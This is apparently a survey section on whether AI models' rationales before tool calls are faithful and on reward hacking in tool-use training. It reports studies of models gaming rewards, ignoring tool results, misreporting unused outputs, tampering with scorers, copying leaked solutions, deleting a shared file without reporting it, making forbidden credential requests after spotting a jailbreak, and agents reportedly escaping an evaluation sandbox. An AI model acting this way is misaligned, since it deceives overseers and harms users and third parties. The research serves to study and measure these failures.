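In the weather example, the rationale ends with "The usual unit there is fahrenheit." A researcher can change "fahrenheit" to "celsius" and let the model write the call from there. If the unit in the call also changes, the sentence influenced it. If the call still uses fahrenheit, the unit came from something else, such as a pattern learned in training.

A researcher should compare how often each unit appears over many calls per version, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that kept a model's reasoning fixed up to its first tool call and generated 16 continuations. The calls differed in what they were meant to do, so the reasoning did not fully determine the call.

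Deleting the whole rationale is harder to interpret, as *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) shows with Qwen3-8B, a model that can run with reasoning on or off. The model had to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent, a choice much like whether to call a tool. It spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent with reasoning off, compared with 23.2% with reasoning on. If deleting a rationale makes this model speak, the cause may therefore be the lack of reasoning rather than the loss of what that rationale said. For this reason, Mendi and Bent also replace the reasoning with neutral filler.

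The same difficulty affects *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), which describes cases where thinking made a model's calls worse. In some, the model tried to do a calculation in its reasoning and never called the code tool, which it used correctly with thinking off. Thinking clearly changed these calls, but the comparison can't show which part of the reasoning text changed them.

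Even a careful edit to the rationale tests only whether the call depends on it. Suppose the model writes "fahrenheit" in every rationale, whatever the city, and then copies the word into the call. Changing the word changes the call, so the rationale passes the test, but the remark about what is usual in San Francisco is still unfaithful because the city didn't affect the choice of unit.

Putting the reasoning before the call guarantees even less. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, add a "think" field to each function, and to its more complex arguments, so that the model writes a reason before each value. They express the result as

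$$P(\text{think}, \text{arguments} \mid x) = P(\text{think} \mid x)\; P(\text{arguments} \mid x, \text{think})$$

where *x* is the request, and say this ensures that the reasoning informs the arguments. But the equation is true of any two pieces of text. If the arguments ignore the reasoning, the last factor is simply *P*(arguments | *x*), and the equation still holds. The extra field raised average pass rates by 1.7 to 2.5 points across seven models, so it was useful. Wei and colleagues didn't test whether editing it changes the arguments.

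### Changing the request

Changing the request tests the earlier step, from the request to the rationale. Replacing San Francisco with Sydney exposes the model's habit of choosing fahrenheit. A researcher can also plant a cue, such as a note in the tool's description that most callers choose celsius. If the model then switches to celsius for San Francisco and writes that celsius is customary there, its rationale omits the reason for the switch.

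Researchers have mostly run this test on question answering, with hints that point to a particular answer. The best-known example is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that the models' reasoning in that study mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases.

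*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found much more disclosure. In 10,506 cases where a misleading hint influenced the answer of one of 12 open-weight models, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 88% of the time. The final answer left it out in nearly two thirds of that 88%. In 11.8% of all cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. The two studies' results are too far apart for either figure to be a good guide to function calls.

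*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that the model was given. In one example, a model is asked whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury. At first it reasons that the coin will sink or get stuck, and answers no. With a hint attributed to a professor, it reasons that the flowing mercury will carry the coin, and answers yes. The hint may have changed the answer by changing the reasoning, in which case editing the reasoning would change the answer too. But a reader still wouldn't learn why the model had changed its view of mercury.

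This test can only detect influences that the researcher thought to vary, so someone who tried only American cities would miss the fahrenheit habit.

### Reading the decision before the rationale

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes numbers called activations. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts something from these activations. To look for an early decision, researchers record the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They train the probe to predict whether the model will call a tool, then test it on new requests.

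Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, used this method to predict something slightly different, whether a model needs a tool for a given task. They built a benchmark of 18 small environments with tasks at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might require arithmetic with numbers in the trillions or facts about an invented place. They first had each model answer without tools, then labeled the tool necessary for the tasks that model failed.

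A probe trained on 900 tasks predicted these labels on 2,250 new ones. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 across six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs the tool than to a random task that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

The probe predicts whether the model would fail without the tool, not whether it will call the tool. With no special instructions, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, even though its activations contained good information about which tasks needed a tool.

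Sun and colleagues also told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. This worked less well than the probe, and the team concludes that such reasoning is "largely superficial". The comparison is uneven because the probe had learned from 900 labeled examples of what the model could and couldn't do, while the models had no such training for their reasoning. Some of the failures were also due to formatting. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the calls it would make but never produced a valid one.

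The team's remedy is good evidence that text before a call can influence the call. Depending on the probe's prediction, a program starts the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or with a sentence saying that it needs one. This reduced calls by 38% on average and accuracy by only 1.7 points. The Llama models only partly followed the sentence, so for them a statement about using a tool was a less reliable guide to whether a call came next.

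In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would actually call a tool. They used part of BFCL and When2Call, which tests when to call a tool and when to answer, ask or decline. Before the first word of reasoning, the probe's predictions had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. They got worse early in the reasoning and were nearly perfect by the end. The probe's early and final predictions agreed more than 80% of the time.

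This doesn't show that the decision was made before the reasoning. The BFCL part mixes requests that the tool fits with requests that it doesn't, and a person could predict most of the calls from the request and the tool's description alone. The probe may only be detecting that a weather tool suits a weather question, which is information the model might then use in its reasoning. The reasoning may also have changed the decision in the cases where the early and final predictions differ.

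Probes can mislead in other ways. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that just before a model writes a candidate answer, its activations must contain the information needed to write that answer. A probe placed just before "San Francisco, CA" in the rationale could detect "CA" even if the model hadn't decided to use it in the call. Mendi and Bent warn that overall accuracy means little when one choice is rare. In their data, the assistant should speak at only about 13% of the moments, so a probe that always predicted silence would be right about 87% of the time.

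Mendi and Bent controlled for such problems and found that when Qwen3-8B reasoned first, its decision became readable during the reasoning. In a version fine-tuned to decide directly, the decision was readable from the prompt. Models therefore do not always decide early, and both the training and the task may affect whether they do.

None of these probes predicts a call's arguments. In the weather example, a probe could probably predict the decision to call `get_weather` from the prompt. But the model has to work out the state and the unit in its rationale, and these may well remain undecided for longer.

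### Pushing the decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues tested whether the early signal influences the call by changing the signal. They took the average of the activations that came before calls and subtracted the average for cases without a call. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model ran. The table gives the percentage of 100 decisions that changed at the strongest setting.

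| Model | When2Call, calls removed | When2Call, calls added | BFCL, calls removed | BFCL, calls added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 49 | 62 | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 18 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning on | 11 | 21 | 58 | 79 |

A similar adjustment taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions.

The reasoning usually changed to fit the new decision. In one case, a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Normally the model called the tool with "Pleasanton" as the city. When the researchers changed its activations to steer it away from calling, its reasoning cited the example "New York, NY" in the tool's description and discussed the missing state at length, and the model asked the user for more details. A reader would find that a sensible reason, perhaps more careful than the original. But the missing state had not kept the model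 from calling the tool before the researchers changed its activations.

Pushing the model toward a call produced weaker justifications. In one case, a user asked to play a song, but the only available tool set the volume. Without the push, the model declined to make a call. With it, the model wrote "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and made that call. Two language models classified the responses and agreed on 58 cases where the push made Qwen3-4B add a call on When2Call. In 53 of these, they found that the reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user wishes.

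These results show that a model can write a plausible rationale for a call that was caused by something else. They are weaker evidence that models normally decide before they reason, because the researchers kept applying the push while the model wrote its reasoning. Qwen3-4B was also easier to push with reasoning on than off. If the reasoning had no effect on the call, turning it on should have made little difference. The push may have altered the reasoning, which then led to the call, or it may have worked better because it acted on more tokens.

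A model can also choose to call a tool without writing any reasoning first. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, on pairs of requests that differed in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a piece of code and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. Adding or removing one pattern of activations before the first token reversed the choice on every held-out pair. In longer customer-service tasks with many tools, removing the pattern stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it turned 70% of text replies into calls.

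Gong and colleagues found that much of the model's tendency to call tools came from the part of the prompt that shows the call format. With only that part present, the model nearly always began a call, whatever kind of verb the request used. If this also holds when reasoning is on, a rationale such as "the user needs code, so I will use the tool" would leave out much of the basis for the call.

### Naming a risk and making the call anyway

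A rationale can also describe the situation accurately but have little effect on the call. Cartagena and Teixeira tested six leading models on requests for forbidden actions, such as exporting patient records or reading passwords, in six regulated fields. Some runs included a system prompt that told the model to check that each call was authorized and to explain any refusal. In 219 of these runs, about 5%, the model still made a forbidden call but refused in its final reply.

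Those refusals appeared in replies to the user after the calls, so they don't test the rationale. The evidence about rationales comes from a separate analysis, in which a program sorted the failures by keywords. In 222 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 254 failures, its reasoning identified the attack before it made the forbidden call. Cartagena and Teixeira call this analysis exploratory because they didn't measure how often the program was wrong.

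In one run, the prompt told Claude to act as an "evil confidant" who ignores security rules. In its reasoning, Claude identified this as an attempt to get around its guidelines and said it should respect access controls. Claude then decided to use the tools and "let the access controls handle" the question of permission, and requested four secret credentials.

This rationale may be a faithful account of a bad decision, since it gives a reason for going ahead and the calls follow from that reason. A person or program reading it would have had a warning before the calls ran. But a developer can't assume that a model will avoid a danger just because its rationale names it. The study doesn't compare training methods, so it can't show whether imitation or reinforcement learning makes this pattern more common.

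### What reinforcement learning does to disclosure

Chen, Benton and colleagues also examined how outcome-based reinforcement learning affects the disclosure of hints. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) summarize this and related work as showing improvement early in training, often followed by a plateau or decline. They also studied the pattern themselves, again on question answering and related tasks without function calls.

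They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and format. At intervals, they added hints to test questions and had a separate model read the reasoning to judge whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced cases the judge caught, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced cases it correctly cleared. If the judge got 80% of each group right, the score would be 0.64.

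In the first 300 steps, the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, it changed by between −0.04 and 0.09 relative to the earlier peak. Training on instruction following, where responses have to meet stated constraints, gave the largest early gain. With mathematics data, the score rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. Function calls also have to meet stated constraints, so training on them might produce similar gains, but nobody tested that in this study.

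The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. The smaller model averaged 0.39 across the test areas after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that it solved the hard problems too rarely to develop consistent reasoning.

A model can disclose more in its reasoning without its answer depending more on that reasoning. Models take in earlier text through attention, a mechanism that gives each earlier token a weight. When answering, the versions that scored higher tended to give more weight to the question and less to the reasoning. But attention is only a rough guide to what influences an answer. When Xiong and colleagues swapped the conclusion at the end of the reasoning, the versions of Qwen3-4B whose answers followed the swap also tended to score well on the hint test. The results for the smaller model were less consistent.

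Both models had gone through SFT on long reasoning before this training began, so the experiment shows what reinforcement learning adds after imitation and doesn't compare the two methods.

Some papers that seem to make the comparison use "faithful" in another sense. *FaithRL* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO did not meaningfully increase the share of faithful reasoning steps. On its mathematics tests, a language model judges faithfulness by comparing each sentence with a correct solution. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, call a step unfaithful if the available evidence doesn't support it. By either standard, "fahrenheit is customary in San Francisco" could count as faithful even if it wasn't why the model chose the unit.

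### Whether rewarding calls favors faithful rationales

Arguably, reinforcement learning should produce more faithful rationales than SFT. It favors text that leads to correct calls, so reasoning that helps the model choose the right call should become more common. The model also writes its own reasoning during training instead of copying a teacher's.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) offers some support from question answering. It counts a step as necessary if the answer depends on it. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74% to 88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks. In several general-purpose models, the share was below 18%. But o4-mini differs from those models in much more than one stage of training. The tasks also included judging whether a text is positive or negative, which a strong model can probably do without writing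 any steps.

Yu and colleagues provide a better comparison in their puzzle experiments, because they trained the same model in different ways. The reasoning influenced the answer more when SFT on teacher explanations came before reinforcement learning. On the eight tasks where they tried this, the causal importance of the reasoning ended at about 0.4 with 64 explanations and about 0.05 with none.

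The argument for reinforcement learning is also weaker for easy function calls, where the model doesn't need the reasoning text to make the call and can fill a required block of reasoning with almost anything. Even text that influences the call can misstate the cause, as the salon case suggests. The worry about the missing state may well have led the model to ask for details, but the researchers' push had caused that worry.

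The argument is strongest where the model has to work something out before it can make the call. If a tool needs the difference between two dates, and the model can only calculate it in writing, then a correct rationale has to contain the calculation. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning was easier to monitor when tasks required real multi-step computation. A developer could therefore expect the rationale to reflect the basis of the call more reliably when the tool's inputs are hard to work out than when the call is a simple weather request.

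### Whether a copied rationale can become the student's own

The main objection to imitation is that the rationale describes, at best, the teacher's basis for the call. Suppose a teacher chose fahrenheit because the city was San Francisco. The student learns to write the same rationale and unit, but it may produce both because they are common at those points in the training text. The rationale would then be false of the student. If someone added the rationale after the call, as with the Celsius call for Palo Alto, it may not even have been true of the teacher.

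But SFT can also make the student's call depend more on the rationale than the teacher's did. In the training traces, the unit in the call almost always matches the unit in the rationale, so the student can easily learn to copy it. A student that does will change its call when someone edits the unit in the rationale. This can happen even when the rationale was written after the call, because the student always sees the rationale first. It would help explain the large effect of teacher explanations in Yu and colleagues' experiment, although those explanations left out the final answers, so the model had to learn to use them during reinforcement learning.

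SFT without rationales can have the opposite effect. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the decision alone, which improved its decisions with reasoning off. With reasoning on, its score fell from 0.536 to 0.367 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then kept the model's own reasoning in the training text but left it out of the loss. The model still reasoned in about 99% of cases, but its decisions didn't improve because the training examples were ones it already got right. GRPO didn't clearly improve the decisions either.

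Even if the student learns to copy the unit from the rationale, the stated reason is true only if the student chooses the unit based on the city. A training set of only American cities doesn't require this, because fahrenheit is always correct. With enough requests about Sydney, always writing fahrenheit would raise the loss under SFT and lower the reward under reinforcement learning. The choice of training requests may therefore affect faithfulness as much as the choice of method.

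## Reward hacking in tool-use training

A model can score well on a call-level or outcome reward while making unnecessary tool calls, ignoring what the tools return, or benefiting from a scoring error. Some of this behavior is reward hacking, and some has simpler causes, such as a gap in the training data.

### Unnecessary calls

Qian and colleagues report the scores below, in percent, on BFCL's irrelevance items, where the model should make no call. The table leaves out one entry that looks like a copying error.

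| Model | Untrained | SFT, 400 examples | SFT, 4,000 examples | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.49 | 60.14 | 71.34 | 18.09 | 56.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.01 | – | 75.12 | 73.87 | 84.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.66 | 8.11 | 72.32 | 52.92 | 76.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.07 | 71.12 | 78.25 | 31.94 | 62.23 |

The smallest model's score fell by 26 points with GRPO and by 64 with PPO, and it ended at 4.52% when the team added a reward for longer rationales. But the untrained model scored 82.49% partly because it could barely make calls at all, getting only 16% of non-live calls right. On a companion test, where at least one tool does fit the request, it made a call 44% of the time before training and every time after GRPO. These scores are consistent with a test of only 18 requests, so they are rough. Some of the apparent loss of judgment therefore comes from the model learning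 to call tools.

With the same reward and data, GRPO raised the irrelevance scores of the two larger Qwen models. The trained 3B model could also sensibly decline to call a tool. In one case, it was asked for the slope of a line, but its tools only analyzed functions in other ways, so it worked out the slope itself.

In the table, the 7B model scores 8.11% after SFT on 400 examples, which means it called a tool on more than nine in ten requests that no tool could meet. SFT has no reward to exploit, so something else must have taught the model to call tools so readily, probably the training examples, which did not explicitly include irrelevance detection. GRPO afterwards raised the score only to 14.19%. The graded formula doesn't cover irrelevance detection either. If the reference contains no call and the model makes none, the score for tool names is zero divided by zero, so the scoring program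 needs a separate rule.

Cheng and colleagues did include such requests, and the model earns the reward on them by writing a fixed refusal phrase. Their BFCL irrelevance scores are much higher:

| Model | Untrained | Binary reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.62 | 98.51 | 95.15 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.44 | 98.62 | 98.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.85 | 96.85 | 95.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.08 | 90.27 | 85.65 |

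With the graded reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 56.44% after training on the data that Qian's team used and 95.15% after training on this data. The prompts also differed, but the data is the more likely explanation. Calling tools too readily is therefore better described as a gap in the data than as reward hacking. If every training request has a suitable tool, no scoring rule can penalize the model for making a call when no tool fits, so the remedy is to add examples of such requests.

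Adding prompts with no suitable tool creates the opposite incentive, to refuse every request. Under a binary reward, a wrong call and a needless refusal both score 0. A fifth of the prompts in this data have no suitable tool, so a model that always refuses scores 0.2 on average. A model that always makes a call scores less than that if it gets fewer than a quarter of the needed calls right. Small models can start training near that level of accuracy.

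Something like this may have happened to Qwen2.5-3B with the graded reward, as its accuracy on live calls fell from 35.09% to 27.68% while its irrelevance score rose. One reason to doubt this is that the graded reward gives partial credit for a flawed call, which should weaken the incentive to refuse.

The skill also transferred unevenly. On ACEBench's irrelevance items, the binary reward lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score from 90% to 60%.

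### Results that the model ignores

A model can also make a sensible call and then take no notice of the result. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this *tool-call hacking*. By their definition, the model earns a high reward by formatting its calls properly and answering correctly, while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return. They trace the problem to the usual reward for research agents:

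$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

Here λ sets how much the format counts relative to the answer. Suppose a user asks in January whether San Francisco or Sydney is warmer. The model makes both weather calls, ignores the temperatures, and answers "Sydney" because it is summer there. The format is valid and the answer is probably right, so the model probably earns the full reward. A researcher could expose this by swapping the two temperatures before the model reads them. A model that relies on the tool results would then answer "San Francisco".

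Call-level rewards are even worse at detecting this, because they don't score the final answer. The program can check whether the model used a result only when a later call depends on it, as when one tool returns the company identifier that the next tool needs.

Ma and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that tool-call hacking happens. The first is that the choice of tools narrows during training. They retrained DeepResearcher, an earlier research agent, with format and answer rewards and one more tool than its original two. They then measured how evenly it spread its calls:

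$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

*K* is the number of tools and *p*ᵢ is the share of calls that go to tool *i*. The measure is 1 if the agent uses every tool equally and 0 if it uses only one. The measure fell during training, and by the end 94.6% of the agent's calls were web searches and 3.2% opened a page. If the rest went to the third tool, the measure was about 0.22.

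Their explanation is that a tool that leads to reward early in training gets reinforced, while the others receive no separate signal and gradually fall out of use. That is plausible, but a narrow choice of tools doesn't prove that the agent ignores what they return. Each web search already returns a snippet from every page, which may be enough to answer many questions.

The second kind of evidence is more direct. Ma and colleagues replaced a tool's output with the single word "content" and let the agent continue. DeepResearcher then output that it had found the information and would now check something else. This is a suitable test because an agent that had processed the result would have detected that it held no information. Ma and colleagues describe the behavior as consistent, but they print only one example and give no rate. They also don't compare the agent with the same model before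 reinforcement learning or after SFT alone. The example therefore shows that a trained agent can behave this way, but not that the reward caused the behavior.

Scores from *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* suggest a limit to how severe the problem can get. The study trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions without tools and another to use a search engine, both with GRPO and a reward for the final answer only.

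| Question set | Trained without search | Trained with search |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.69 | 66.81 |
| HotpotQA | 24.96 | 49.06 |
| 2Wiki | 27.47 | 47.80 |
| MuSiQue | 8.77 | 22.30 |

A model that ignored every search result should score about as well as the copy without search. On HotpotQA, the copy with search scored nearly twice as high, so an outcome reward taught it to use what it found, at least much of the time. On TriviaQA, the copy without search scored 80% as high as the copy with search. A model that searched but ignored the results would lose little of its score there, and a developer looking only at the score could easily miss the problem.

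This also helps explain why search tools are more exposed to reward hacking than code tools. Ma and colleagues exclude code and mathematics tools from their study because the output of these tools often becomes the answer directly and failures are easy to see. A search result is only evidence that the model has to interpret and combine with other evidence, and the model may already know the answer.

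Models can ignore the output of code as well. In one example from the tool-call reward study, a model had to find a remainder after dividing by 1,000. Its program returned nothing. It tried much the same code again, then wrote that the output "indicates" a remainder of 336, when the right answer was 321. An outcome reward gives this attempt nothing because the answer is wrong. A made-up number between 0 and 999 is almost never correct, whereas a made-up answer to a two-option question is correct half the time. The type of tool therefore probably matters less than how easily the model can answer correctly without it.

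### When the checker is wrong

The scoring described so far is correct but incomplete. Scoring can also be wrong, as when a strict matcher rejects a valid call because it differs from the reference. This matters most for free text, because two good search queries for the same fact, or two polite emails, seldom use the same words.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the Palo Alto example, where the reference call asks for Celsius. Three attempts choose Fahrenheit and one chooses Celsius, and all are otherwise correct. Under both the binary and graded rewards, the Celsius call gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others each get −0.58. The model learns the habits of whoever wrote the references, and its reward rises without its calls getting any better. A benchmark that matches calls in the same way may reward the same habits, so its scores might not reveal the problem.

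A developer can replace the reference with a judge. The tool-call reward study trains a small model to score each call in a search task. The training labels come from DeepSeek-R1, which reads the whole attempt and labels a call 1 if it was both necessary and well made, and 0 otherwise. A judge can accept different wordings, but the labels contain mistakes. In a sample of 100 attempts, human reviewers found 89% of the labels accurate for necessity and 89% for quality. A panel of three models, including DeepSeek-R1, found 86% accurate for necessity and 75% for quality.

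Scoring every call also created an incentive to make fewer calls. Later calls tend to score lower because they build on earlier mistakes. Suppose two attempts each make two searches. Both first searches score 0.9, and the second searches score 0.5 and 0.7. If the training program compares all four scores together, the average is 0.75, and even the better second search has a negative advantage of −0.30. Training therefore discourages second searches, even the better one. The study fixes this by comparing first searches only with each other, and second searches only with each other. The better second search then has an advantage of 1.

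The study gives the average number of calls per question under each method:

| Question set | All calls compared together | Each turn compared separately |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.99 | 2.59 |
| TriviaQA | 1.93 | 2.44 |
| PopQA | 2.00 | 2.48 |
| HotpotQA | 2.42 | 2.68 |
| 2Wiki | 2.81 | 3.01 |
| MuSiQue | 3.01 | 3.19 |
| Bamboogle | 2.37 | 2.68 |
| Average | 2.36 | 2.72 |

The study calls the lower counts reward hacking, and the model did have an incentive to make fewer calls. But the results for each question set are weaker evidence of hacking than the average is. The model cut about half a call per question on the first three sets, which mostly need one fact, and only 0.2 to 0.3 on the other four, which need several. Some of the missing calls may therefore have been redundant.

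One of the study's examples shows that an extra search can do harm. A model asked who wrote a country song found the songwriter's name on its first search, but then searched again and answered with the singer's name. Another model stopped after one search and answered correctly. Call counts alone therefore can't distinguish a model that is only avoiding penalties from one that has become efficient. To tell them apart, a developer would have to check whether the skipped calls would have changed the answers.

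The evidence of reward hacking in tool-use training is mostly indirect. For example, Zhang and colleagues attributed their lower scores under partial credit to hacking.

### Exploiting the test environment

Clearer cases come from tests of finished models, where reviewers read what the model did. In July 2026, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, published a study of cheating by five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models had to find hidden strings, called flags, inside simulated computer systems, and each task had rules and an intended route. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five used workarounds or broke the rules. GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked.

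AISI uses the word "cheating" without necessarily implying intent to deceive. It lists behavior others had already documented, including trying to find the scoring function, searching for existing solutions, and writing answers directly into a program.

NIST, the US standards institute, counted such cases on 40 security tasks from the benchmark Cybench. GPT-5 solved a task with a flag or walkthrough from the internet in three cases, o3 did so in one, and the other models in none. NIST also describes lookups on SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to repair a real fault in a software library. The library's developers have since fixed the fault, so a model can download a newer version and copy the repair.

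These lookups are almost the reverse of tool-call hacking, because the model's answer depends completely on the tool's result. The problem is that the result contains the solution. A test for ignored results would miss this, since altering the downloaded code would change the repair too. To catch both problems, a developer has to check whether the model used the result and whether it should have had access to it.

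InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a far more serious case. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents escaped the controlled environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

None of these cases shows that training taught the model to cheat, since a model can also find a shortcut for the first time during a test. But if developers trained a model on a flag-finding task and rewarded it for the flag alone, every successful shortcut would become more likely. NIST notes that developers who use reinforcement learning have to design training tasks so that unintended solutions don't earn a high reward.

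### Whether imitation avoids the problem

SFT doesn't reward the student, so it can't discover a shortcut by trial and error, but it can copy one from the teacher. If a teacher ignored the two temperatures and guessed "Sydney", the student learns to write the same calls followed by the same unsupported answer.

Filtering the traces removes only the faults that the filter checks for. A program that keeps every trace with a correct answer would keep lucky guesses, just as an outcome reward would reward them. Even Ma and colleagues, who set out to prevent this behavior, filter their teacher's traces mainly by form. They keep a trace if it has 3 to 10 steps and its citations are consistent and refer to sources that the tools returned. A trace could pass even if its reasoning didn't use those sources.

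The larger difference is how far each method spreads a shortcut. Suppose that 2% of a teacher's traces use a shortcut that always gives the right answer, while the other traces solve the task as intended and succeed half the time. A student trained on all the traces would use the shortcut about 2% of the time. If the developer first discards the traces with wrong answers, the shortcut's share of the remaining traces rises to 3.9%.

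Reinforcement learning in effect repeats that selection on the model's own attempts. If each round doubled the odds of the shortcut in the same way, its share would reach 95% after ten rounds. Imitation passes on a teacher's shortcuts about as often as they appear, while reinforcement learning can make a rare one dominant. Many developers use SFT first and reinforcement learning second, so a model could learn a shortcut from the teacher's traces and then use it more often because it is rewarded.

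This calculation assumes that the shortcut succeeds more often than doing the task as intended. When scoring detects the shortcut, the same process removes it, but SFT on unfiltered traces would not.

### Cheating by current agents

The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

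| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

InternetUA, which gives the figures for the Claude models and Grok, reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst.

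The table shows that an agent can be capable without cheating often, but it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The models also differ in size, data and safety training, and their developers don't publish everything they did. Google DeepMind's three models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Nvidia's recent reports describe using SFT, reinforcement learning and distillation together, so a high score for one of its models can't be attributed to any one of these methods.

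An agent's surroundings can matter as much as its training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

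Among agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone and 33% did in teams with a shared but still empty record of submissions. Vaid traced the increase to a single sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that didn't receive it. Telling a model how its work will be checked can therefore be enough to make it try to pass the check rather than do the task.

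An accepted cheat in the record had a much larger effect. Of the agents who saw one, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating still spread when cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw them cheated too. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, or they may have learned a method that worked, since no correct solution could pass the test. Vaid finds some support for both explanations.

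In networks of 256 agents where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, every agent in these networks followed the rule. In small teams, warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating when no cheat had been accepted. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

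Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may be part of the reason. But the study used only released models with fixed weights, so it can't separate the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning. Separating them would require training copies of one model in different ways and giving them the same test, and Vaid calls for such comparisons.

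The results do matter when choosing a source of teacher traces. If a developer fine-tunes a new model on the accepted work of agent teams, the model is trained to imitate any cheats that passed the check.

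## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the call

When the reward depends only on the call, a rationale that merely precedes the call can score as well as one that guides it. Several teams have therefore added rewards for the rationale or for how the model uses tool results. Both are harder for a program to check than a call, so each team had to choose a proxy that a program or a second model could measure.

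### Two rewards for one rationale

Cheng and colleagues train models with a method called R2IF, which adds two rewards to the binary reward:

$$R = 3R_{\text{binary}} + R_{\text{help}} + R_{\text{text}}$$

The factor of 3 keeps correct calls more important than the other two parts.

The first added reward, *R*_help, favors rationales that help a student model make the right call. It is the team's usefulness score, computed with the same version of Llama-3.2-3B as the student and five attempts per rationale. If the student gets the San Francisco call right 40% of the time by itself and every time after reading the rationale about the "City, State" format, the reward for that rationale is 0.6. A rationale that covers only the choice of the weather tool would probably leave the success rate at 40% and get a reward of zero, and a misleading one would get a negative reward.

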